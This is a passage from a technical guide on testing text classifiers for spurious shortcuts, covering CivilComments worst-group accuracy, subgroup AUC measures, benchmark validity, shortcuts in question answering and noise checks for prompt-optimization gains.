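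For most of the datasets, an expert took one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by whether they fool a particular model, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. They also point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model misplaces the boundary between labels, but a pass shows only that it handled the few changes tested. A failure identifies the cue only if the experts recorded what each edit changed.

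### Natural comments: CivilComments-WILDS

To estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes on a real site, testers need comments that people wrote. CivilComments-WILDS has 448,000 of them, posted under online articles. Koh and colleagues split the articles at random, keeping all comments on one article in the same set. This gave 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. Crowd workers decided by majority vote whether each comment was toxic and which identities it mentioned.

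The benchmark tracks eight identities: *male*, *female*, *LGBTQ*, *Christian*, *Muslim*, *other religions*, *Black* and *White*. Later papers sometimes list others. Koh and colleagues combined five of the original categories, including *transgender* and *bisexual*, into *LGBTQ*, and another five, including *Jewish* and *atheist*, into *other religions*, to make the groups large enough to measure. They left out mental illness because too few comments mentioned it.

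Each of the eight identities has one group of toxic comments and one of harmless comments, which makes 16 groups. The groups overlap, because a comment about Black women counts under both *Black* and *female*, and many comments belong to no group. A model's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The split by label is necessary because a model could be equally accurate on comments about two identities but make different errors, mostly flagging harmless comments for one and mostly missing toxic comments for the other.

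The original baselines used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst cell. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and harmless comments equally often during training, average accuracy fell to 89.8% and worst-cell accuracy rose to 69.2%. Four other methods, which also used information about whether a comment mentioned Black people, scored between 65.6% and 70.0% on the worst cell. These results date from 2020 and 2021, and later methods have exceeded them.

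The next table shows the size of each cell in the test set and the results of another baseline. Koh and colleagues trained this baseline to reduce the larger of its average losses on toxic and harmless comments, and gave it no information about identities. The toxic shares and balanced accuracies are calculated from the published figures.

| Identity | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Toxic share | Accuracy on harmless | Accuracy on toxic | Balanced accuracy |
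|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% | 76.1% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% | 81.8% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
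| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% | 80.9% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model wrongly flags the harmless ones, with only *male* and *other religions* slightly out of order. It flags 28% of harmless comments about Black people and 7% of those about Christians. A model that uses identity as a cue for toxicity would be expected to show this pattern, although the harmless comments may also be harder to classify for some identities than for others.

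Yet the worst cell in this table is *toxic* comments about Christians, which the model misses 31% of the time. Koh and colleagues also single out a toxic cell for the ordinary model, which was 57.4% accurate on toxic comments about other religions. A model that took identity terms as a sign of toxicity would catch more of these comments, so these errors are not direct evidence of that shortcut.

Many readers of the benchmark have treated worst-cell accuracy as a measure of how much a model relies on identity. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) took their method's high worst-cell accuracy as a sign that it relied on identity less than other methods did, and the low accuracy of ordinary training as a sign that it exploited the correlation. High worst-cell accuracy does rule out the crudest shortcut, since a model that flagged every mention of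 an identity would get all the harmless cells wrong. But one has to look at the individual cells to tell whether a moderate score reflects reliance on identity.

### Comparing error rates

The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that a model flags, and the *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it misses. If the FPR is higher for one identity, the model suppresses more harmless discussion of that group, while a higher FNR lets more abuse of the group through.

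Dixon and colleagues summarized the variation across terms by adding up each term's distance from the overall rate:

False-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

Here *t* runs over the identity terms, and the false-negative sum is calculated the same way. For their original model, they reported 74.13 for false positives and 36.73 for false negatives. A sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51, so these totals presumably cover all ten of their training runs. In that case, a typical term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 points, and its false-negative rate by about 7. Like the counterfactual token fairness gap, the sum does not show the direction of the differences.

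### AUC and what it can hide

All these error rates depend on the *threshold*, the score above which the classifier flags a comment. The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUC, is a common measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of toxic comments flagged against the share of harmless comments flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5.

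One might compute the AUC separately for the comments about each group, but this can miss the shortcut. Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the group | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 |
| Background (all others) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

Among the comments that mention the group, every toxic one scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. The AUC is also 1 for the background comments. But mentioning the group has raised all the scores in the first row, so no single threshold works for both rows. A threshold of 0.5 flags every toxic comment, but also all three harmless comments that mention the group. A threshold of 0.87 flags none of those three, but misses every toxic comment in the background.

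Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed three AUCs, in which "positive" means toxic:

- *Subgroup AUC* compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means that the model is likely to flag harmless mentions.
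- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value means that the model is likely to miss abuse of the group.

The example has nine pairs for BPSN AUC. The toxic comment at 0.60 scores higher than none of the harmless mentions, the one at 0.70 scores higher than one, and the one at 0.80 scores higher than two, so the value is 3/9, or 0.33. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. The first public version of Perspective had almost the same pattern on template phrases with "homosexual", with a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. That BPSN AUC means a harmless phrase with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic phrase with another term more than half the time.

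Dixon and colleagues had tried to solve the problem with *pinned AUC*, which is computed on comments about the group mixed with an equally large sample of all comments. The team later found that pinned AUC varied with the share of toxic comments in each group, which differs widely in real data. The three newer AUCs avoid this because each compares one set of toxic comments with one set of harmless comments, whatever their sizes.

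A shift in scores can also be too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. The *average equality gaps* (AEGs) detect such shifts by comparing comments with the same label:

Positive AEG = P(toxic comment about the group scores higher than toxic background comment) − ½

The negative AEG makes the same comparison between harmless comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher. (One of the paper's definitions, written as an integral, has the opposite sign, but the paper's tables use the sign given here.) In the twelve-comment example, both gaps are 0.5. For "bisexual", the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.97 but a negative AEG of 0.35. A harmless phrase with the word scored above other harmless phrases 85% of the time, but seldom above toxic ones.

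Borkan and colleagues simulated several ways in which a group's scores can differ from the background to find out which measures react.

| Scores for the group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
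| Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In the first row, the AEGs are close to their maximum even though one threshold still works almost perfectly for everyone, so a large gap does not necessarily cause errors. None of the measures detects the fifth pattern, in which the group's scores vary more but do not overlap.

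Koh and colleagues used worst-cell accuracy in their benchmark instead of these AUCs. They wanted a simpler measure, and they argued that subgroup AUCs can mislead because they assume a classifier can use a different threshold for each group. This objection is fair for subgroup AUC but weaker for BPSN and BNSP AUC, which fall when a single threshold does not work for both the group and the background. But no AUC measures how many errors a site will make at the threshold it uses.

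### Worst cell or balanced accuracy?

Some researchers report *worst-group balanced accuracy*, the lowest balanced accuracy for any identity, instead of accuracy on the worst cell. Which identity a model handles worst can depend on the measure. In the CivilComments table, the worst cell is for *Christian*, but *LGBTQ* has the lowest balanced accuracy.

For a single identity, if *a* is the accuracy on harmless comments and *b* the accuracy on toxic ones, then

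worst cell = (*a* + *b*)/2 − |*a* − *b*|/2.

The first term is balanced accuracy and the second is a penalty for unequal accuracies. For *Christian* this gives 80.9 − 11.7 = 69.2. A model can therefore raise its worst-cell accuracy by making the two accuracies more equal, without getting better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

In an invented example, a developer lowers a classifier's threshold so that it flags more comments. The comments' scores stay the same.

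| | Identity A, harmless | Identity A, toxic | Identity B, harmless | Identity B, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| After | 80% | 75% | 73% | 80% |

The stricter model improves the worst cell from 60% to 73% but lowers worst-group balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 76.5%. If the identities are equally common and a tenth of the comments about each are toxic, average accuracy falls from 89.5% to 76.6%. Every AUC stays the same because the ranking has not changed. The stricter model also treats the identities less equally, since the difference between their false-positive rates grows from 5 to 7 points.

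Part of the jump from 56.0% to 69.2% among the WILDS baselines probably arose this way. The method behind it balanced only toxic and harmless comments and had no information about identities. As with the generative classifiers, a fair comparison would require both models to flag the same share of comments.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) measured a similar effect on US census data. Adjusting thresholds to equalize error rates between groups defined by race and sex lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, but worst-group balanced accuracy by only 3.2. Most of the apparent harm therefore disappeared when both labels counted equally.

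Balanced accuracy can hide a large gap between a model's accuracy on harmless comments and its accuracy on toxic ones. Suppose one model gets 70% of both right, while another catches every toxic comment about a group but flags 60% of the harmless ones, as a model with a strong identity shortcut would. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70%, but their worst-cell accuracies are 70% and 40%. *Worst-group balanced accuracy* can also hide a drop in accuracy on the more common label. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) acknowledges that balanced accuracy may not reflect a decline in large groups, but uses it because a model that always predicts the more common label can get a high plain accuracy and appear perfectly fair. It is safest to report the accuracy of every cell, which takes only 16 numbers for CivilComments-WILDS.

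### What a tester has to state

A score can be compared with others only if the tester states which groups it covers, including any that were merged. The benchmark's *other religions* group combines comments about Jewish people and atheists, so a model could treat the two very differently without the score showing it. The benchmark also doesn't measure combinations such as Black women separately, because there are too few examples. Naming the worst group also helps, although random variation can change which group that is. Tomar compared runs of an ordinary model with different random seeds, which also changed the sampled data, and found that the worst group differed in 58% of comparable cases.

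The tester should also state the threshold, how it was chosen and whether every group shares it. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which false-positive and false-negative rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments, then applied it to the templates. Whether groups share a threshold can matter more than the training method. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found this in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, which tested image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The set should include the correct label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets included it for 89% of all images but only 51% of images in the worst group. The training method changed the worst-group figure by up to 36 points when all groups shared a threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. A moderation service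 could use separate thresholds only if it could reliably detect which group a comment mentions.

A model's flags are more often correct when toxic comments make up more of the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of toxic comments and flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test that is half toxic, like the templates, 92% of its flags are correct. On Wikipedia comments, of which 9.6% are toxic, 56% of its flags are correct. Average accuracy also changes with the balance of labels, but the false positive rate, false negative rate and AUCs do not, as long as the mix of comments within each label stays the same.

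Finally, the tester has to state which data and measure the developers used to select the model. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one that does best on validation data. In the threshold example, they would choose the more lenient version if they used average accuracy or worst-group balanced accuracy, and the stricter one if they used worst-cell accuracy. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that knowing which group each example belongs to matters more for selecting a model than for training it. A method that trains without identity labels may therefore still depend on them if its developers used them to choose the final version.

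## Checking whether a benchmark result can be trusted

A tester who states the groups, the threshold and the selection rule can still draw the wrong conclusion from a score. The benchmark may not measure reliance on the cue, the out-of-distribution data may contain the same shortcut as the training data, or the gain may be no larger than chance would produce.

### Does the benchmark measure reliance on the cue?

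Benchmarks that measure how well a training method weakens shortcuts should rank methods in roughly the same order. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that the rankings often conflict. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in varied settings.

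They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- *Ordinary training fails.* A model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Methods get different scores.* The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across the 22 methods.
- *Similar benchmarks agree.* Two benchmarks should rank methods alike if spurious correlations make both tasks harder to a similar degree, and should agree less as that degree differs.

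To compare benchmarks in this way, Bell and colleagues introduce a statistic, K:

K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst group in the test data. M_ERM is a model with ordinary training. M_RW is the same model trained with a weight of N / N_g on each example, where N is the number of training examples and N_g the number in that example's group, so rare groups count for as much as common ones. A high K means that reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. For example, if the ordinary model typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted model gives it 0.54, K is about 1. (This assumes natural logarithms and an average over examples, which the size of the published values suggests.)

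K depends on the model as well as the data, unlike a count of how often the cue and the label coincide. K fell when Bell and colleagues covered the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise, because the model could no longer make much use of them. It rose when they covered the birds instead.

For each benchmark, they then calculated how strongly its scores for the methods correlated with those on every other benchmark, and how fast that correlation fell as the difference in K grew. The last column of the table gives the fall per unit of K, which should be clearly positive for a valid benchmark.

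| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

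Bell and colleagues made two of these sets to check their method. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same K. In Animals vs. Plants, the label correlates with the continent where the photograph was taken, which a model can hardly detect, and K is low. CivilComments meets all three requirements, MultiNLI meets the first two but fails the agreement test, and ImageNetBG, another set of photographs, meets none.

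The verdicts on the two text benchmarks are less secure than the table suggests. Bell and colleagues calculated K with BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, and they say that K values from different models are not comparable. They therefore left CivilComments out of a later experiment, since the only other text benchmark was MultiNLI, which they had found invalid. But the agreement scores for CivilComments and MultiNLI rest largely on such comparisons with image benchmarks. The two text benchmarks form only one pair, too few to show whether agreement falls with distance. Waterbirds also had an advantage over both text benchmarks because it was compared with a near copy that has an identical K and presumably ranks the methods in much the same way.

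What K measures on these two datasets is also uncertain. Reweighting by group gives more weight to toxic comments, because they are a minority for every identity. In Koh and colleagues' baselines, just balancing the two labels raised worst-cell accuracy considerably. The K of 1.00 for CivilComments may therefore partly reflect the rarity of toxic comments rather than reliance on identity terms. Comparing M_RW with a model trained with only the labels balanced would help separate these two explanations.

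For MultiNLI, a K near zero could mean that the negation cue contributes little to the errors in the worst group, or that reweighting failed to stop the model from using the cue. The second is possible because large networks can memorize reweighted counterexamples, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed. Bell and colleagues trained each model only until its validation loss levelled off, which limits memorization but may not prevent it. They present the result as a criticism of using MultiNLI for a purpose its makers did not intend, not of the dataset itself. Counterfactual edits would reveal more about whether an NLI model relies on negation than its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI would.

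Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a training method by calculating K for one's own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. On five of eight image datasets, this did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average. The gains were mostly small, such as 59.3% instead of 58.7% on photographs of household objects from around the world. The procedure requires group labels, and K becomes less informative as errors in those labels increase. Nobody can yet apply it properly to text, because that would require several valid benchmarks with K calculated from the same language model.

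### Does the new test set contain the old shortcut?

A model that relies on a spurious cue can still score well on a test set from a different source if the cue usually points to the correct label there too. Suppose model A relies on a cue and is right on 95% of the examples where the cue points to the correct label and on 60% of the others. Model B ignores the cue and is right on 85% of both. If the cue is right 90% of the time in the original data, A scores 91.5% there and B scores 85%. On new data where the cue is right 85% of the time, A scores 89.8% and B still scores 85%. B scores higher than A only when the cue is right less than about 71% of the time.

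In this example, the model with the higher in-distribution accuracy also has the higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line* when it holds across many models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived conditions that a distribution shift must meet to reveal reliance on a spurious feature, and showed that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading benchmarks they examined, and concluded that such benchmarks probably do not contain a harmful shift in the spurious correlation. ERM often had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy on these benchmarks, which would be surprising if relying on shortcuts lowered that accuracy. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*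 (2025), the team also applied its framework to Civil Comments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

When models that score higher on a standard test set also score higher on a challenge benchmark, that is a reason to look more closely at the benchmark, but it does not prove the benchmark is flawed. McCoy and colleagues built HANS so that guessing from word overlap would fail, yet the five models that Tu and colleagues compared rank in the same order on HANS as on MultiNLI. Better pretraining improved both scores. The pattern is more informative among models of similar general ability that differ in how much they use the cue.

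An average over the whole test set can also hide the examples where the cue misleads, such as the 15% in the invented case on which A scores 60% and B 85%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such examples. They found coherent subsets, some with more than half of the test data, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. A search over many subsets can find some patterns by chance, so such a subset is most convincing if the pattern also holds for models not used in the search.

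### Shared shortcuts in question answering

The most direct comparison between out-of-distribution scores and known shortcuts comes from extractive question answering, in which a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. One shortcut is to answer a "who" question with the first person named in the passage.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for the task. Five were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the team trained the other five. One set of rankings used the models' accuracy on five other datasets that earlier researchers had treated as out-of-distribution tests. The other used how much the models relied on five known shortcuts: choosing an answer close to words from the question,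 choosing the first name of the right type, matching rare words, expecting the answer to repeat words from the question, and expecting an answer of a certain length.

To measure reliance on the shortcut, they used a method from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023). It divides SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, then compares the model's accuracy on each group. The method estimates a range for each accuracy by repeated sampling and counts only the gap between the ranges, so small chance differences are not counted as reliance.

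The team compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the team trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its average relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut could not solve.

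| Dataset | τ with the ranking by reliance | Pairs in the same order | Loss after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% | 3.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives τ as 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.)

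Accuracy on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions was therefore a worse indicator of reliance on these shortcuts than ordinary accuracy on SQuAD. With only ten models, τ between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so neither dataset shows a clear relation. The differences among the top four are also too small to interpret. Part of their high τ probably reflects general ability, since BERT-base came last or nearly last on almost everything.

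The choice of test set affected which model looked most robust. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, though its lead on NewsQA was only about half a point. However, its average loss on questions that the shortcuts could not solve was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts. That is about 29% more, although the paper reports 23%.

The training experiment supports the explanation that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on the other datasets also lost accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts did not apply, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Some of that difference may arise because these models were not trained on SQuAD and did worse on its harder questions. But even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three and four, respectively, of the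 seven shortcuts the team examined. TriviaQA had the highest τ as a test set but was among the worst datasets for training, so a good test set is not necessarily good training data. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distorts their rankings, because the scores partly reflect how well a model handles section markers and references inside the passages.

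Mikula and colleagues had already found that some training methods made a model rely less on a shortcut but lowered its accuracy on other datasets, while others increased both reliance and accuracy. They also warn that questions a shortcut cannot solve may simply be harder. For instance, long answers leave more room for a mismatch with the reference answer. They therefore also measured the gap in accuracy between the easier and harder questions for human annotators. They recommend reporting accuracy on the harder questions alongside the gap, since a model can shrink the gap by getting worse on the easier ones.

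The same check works for toxicity. Before testing a classifier on comments from a new site, one can measure how strongly the cue correlates with the label there. Mentions of gay people correlate with toxicity on both Wikipedia and Civil Comments, though less strongly on Civil Comments, so a model that raises its score for "gay" may still benefit on average. Mentions of heterosexual people correlate with toxicity only on Civil Comments. Moving a classifier from one site to the other would therefore test reliance on "heterosexual" more harshly than reliance on "gay".

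### Is the best result better than luck?

Even with a suitable benchmark, a researcher who tries many methods and reports the best one will usually find some improvement. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured the size of this effect in *prompt optimization*, where a program starts from a *seed prompt*, has a language model write other versions, tests them on labeled examples and keeps the best.

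They ran several such programs on three yes-or-no tasks: detecting toxicity in CivilComments, contradictions in MultiNLI, and toxicity in six languages. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, labeled the texts. Besides the optimized prompts, they tested eleven edited versions of the seed prompt that changed only its rule for uncertain cases. These versions show what making the model stricter or more lenient can achieve on its own. They scored each prompt by its worst-group balanced accuracy. Every group had about the same number of examples with each label.

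Suppose two prompts are no better than the seed, but because the test set is finite, each is equally likely to look two points better or two points worse. The better-looking one will show a gain of two points three times out of four and a loss of two points otherwise, for an average gain of one point. With five such prompts, the average gain of the best is 1.9 points. Real prompts are not independent in this way, because they all answer the same questions. Marchenko and Somov estimated the effect from the predictions themselves:

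1. Run the seed and all N prompts on the same test examples and save the answers.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size by picking examples at random, with repeats allowed, separately within each combination of group and label. Use the same draw for every prompt.
3. Calculate each prompt's gain over the seed on this draw and subtract its gain on the original test set. What remains is noise around zero, as if the prompt were no better than the seed.
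4. Record the largest of the N remainders.
5. Repeat this 4,000 times.

The average of the recorded values is the *chance baseline*, the expected gain from the best of N prompts when none is truly better. The 95th percentile of these values is the *noise ceiling*. The p-value is the share of values at or above the observed best gain.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
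| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Test examples | 3,584 | 4,991 | 2,907 |
| Prompts compared with the seed | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling (points) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. The best gain exceeded the noise ceiling only on MultiNLI. Some prompts may still have helped on CivilComments, because a real gain of three points for one identity could easily go unnoticed under a ceiling of five. Testing on the full benchmark would help, but its smallest cell has only 520 comments, compared with about 200 per cell here, so the margin of error would shrink by little more than a third.

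Results for the whole test set are more precise, and they suggest that the prompts mainly changed how readily Gemma flagged comments. Accuracy on whichever label the model handled worse rose significantly for 14 prompts and fell significantly for 17. Balanced accuracy did not rise significantly for any prompt, and the largest gain was 0.7 points, less than the 0.8 expected by chance. One optimized prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments about Black people by 22 points, which would look like a large improvement on its own. But it caught only 60.8% of the toxic comments about them, down from 82.4%, so balanced accuracy for that group barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%.

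### When another group becomes the worst

Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. With the seed prompt, Gemma's lowest balanced accuracy was 72.1%, on Amharic. One optimized prompt raised this to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the worst language, so the reported worst-group gain was only 74.5 − 72.1 = 2.4 points. The worst-group gain is never larger than the gain of the group that was originally worst, because the new minimum cannot be higher than that group's new score.

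The Amharic gain did not come only from flagging more comments. With the optimized prompt, Gemma caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones. With the best edit that changed only strictness, it caught 76% and wrongly flagged 30%. Marchenko and Somov had named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data, so they did not pick it because of a lucky result. They treat the German decline as noise, which is reasonable after correcting for testing six languages. But the decline would have been significant if German had been the only language tested, and someone running a German forum would want more data before adopting the prompt.

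A second optimized prompt raised the minimum more (by 3.4 points) but improved Amharic less (by 5.5 points). A developer who wants the highest minimum would choose this prompt, while one who mainly wants to help Amharic speakers would choose the first.

### How the number of groups changes the verdict

Dividing a test set into more groups leaves fewer examples in each, so the margin of error for each group grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups. With ten groups, it is about three times as wide as for the whole test set. To isolate this effect, Marchenko and Somov kept the MultiNLI examples and predictions the same and assigned the examples to groups at random. With a single group, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the seed prompt, but with ten random groups typically none was, although the average size of the differences had not changed.

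Taking the minimum over groups adds further noise because different groups can be the worst in different samples. On CivilComments, the worst identity stayed the worst in only 47% of the resampled test sets, compared with more than 90% for the worst genre and the worst language. When the researchers split the CivilComments test set in half, only 60% of the differences in worst-group accuracy that were clear in one half were also clear, with the same sign, in the other. For mean balanced accuracy over the groups, the figure was 89%. The worst-group differences that didn't hold up usually became too uncertain to detect, and none clearly reversed.

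Merging groups can hide a problem in one of them. Testers should choose groups based on whom the errors affect and then collect enough examples of each, instead of merging groups until a result becomes significant.

### Does the gain carry over to another model?

Four optimized prompts significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on the group where it had been least accurate. Two were for Amharic and two for *verbatim*, a MultiNLI genre of writing about language. Marchenko and Somov gave these prompts, unchanged, to GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the seed prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and did poorly on mostly the same groups. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy in percentage points, with an asterisk for significant changes.

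| Optimizer and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA (second run), Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, *verbatim* | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, *verbatim* | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over to the other models. Two of the four prompts made those models significantly worse: the APE prompt on both models and the GEPA prompt for *verbatim* on GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because the optimizers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular errors. Prompts picked because they did well normally do somewhat less well when tested again, but luck in the first test would only shrink the gains towards zero. A developer who switches models should therefore test an optimized prompt again, even if the new model is equally accurate overall.

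This evidence about transfer comes from four prompts and two other models. The task models were small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026 and answered in at most 16 tokens, too few to reason step by step. Stronger models might respond differently to the same instructions. All three tasks had two labels and balanced test sets. Only five of the 18 predictions the researchers wrote down before collecting the data held fully, while four held in part and nine failed.

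### Seven checks for a reported gain

Marchenko and Somov turn their findings into seven checks. The first six need only saved predictions, and they apply to training methods as well as prompts. Researchers comparing training methods should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because resampling the test examples does not capture the variation between training runs.

1. Calculate results for the whole test set without groups. If accuracy on the weaker label rises but balanced accuracy does not, the model has probably only become stricter or more lenient.
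2. Repeat the comparison with random groups of the same size. If they give the same result as the real groups, the result is probably not specific to those groups.
3. Report the number of candidates, the chance baseline and the noise ceiling next to the best gain. Calculate the ceiling from the candidates themselves. Marchenko and Somov found that simple edits of the seed gave too low a ceiling, because optimized prompts changed about twice as many answers.
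4. Resample the test set and report how often the worst group stays the worst.
5. State the number of groups and the margin of error, and see whether the finding holds with a different number. On MultiNLI, two prompts were significantly better across the ten genres, but nine were when the only groups were speech and writing.
6. Report the gain for the group that was worst at the start, as well as the gain in the minimum.
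7. Run the chosen prompt on a second model and test the difference between the two models' gains. For the prompts that mattered, this cost less than $2.50 per benchmark. Before correlating the effects of many prompts across models, check that each model's effects agree between two halves of the test set. On CivilComments, GPT-4o-mini's effects on the initially worst group did not, so a correlation with Gemma's would have meant nothing.

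## Testing large language models for shortcuts

A developer can make a toxicity classifier out of a large language model just by writing a prompt. If that classifier flags harmless comments about gay people, the shortcut may have come from the model's *pretraining* on huge amounts of text, from later *fine-tuning* on labeled examples, from the instruction in the prompt, or from the examples in the prompt. A tester can separate these sources by changing one at a time.

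| Possible source | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | How often the cue matches the label in the examples | Model, instruction, test texts |
| Instruction | Its wording, including whether it mentions the cue | Model, examples, test texts |
| Fine-tuning | How often the cue matches the label in the fine-tuning data | Starting model, amount of data, test texts |
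| Pretraining | Whether the test text contains the cue | Model, a neutral instruction, no examples |

Suppose a model given a neutral instruction and no examples flags as toxic 12% of harmless comments that mention gay people, and 5% of the same comments after the mention is edited out. This 7-point difference exists before the developer adds any examples. With eight balanced examples in the prompt, the model flags 11% and 5%. With eight examples in which only the toxic ones mention gay people, it flags 20% and 6%. Compared with the balanced examples, the biased ones widen the difference from 6 points to 14.

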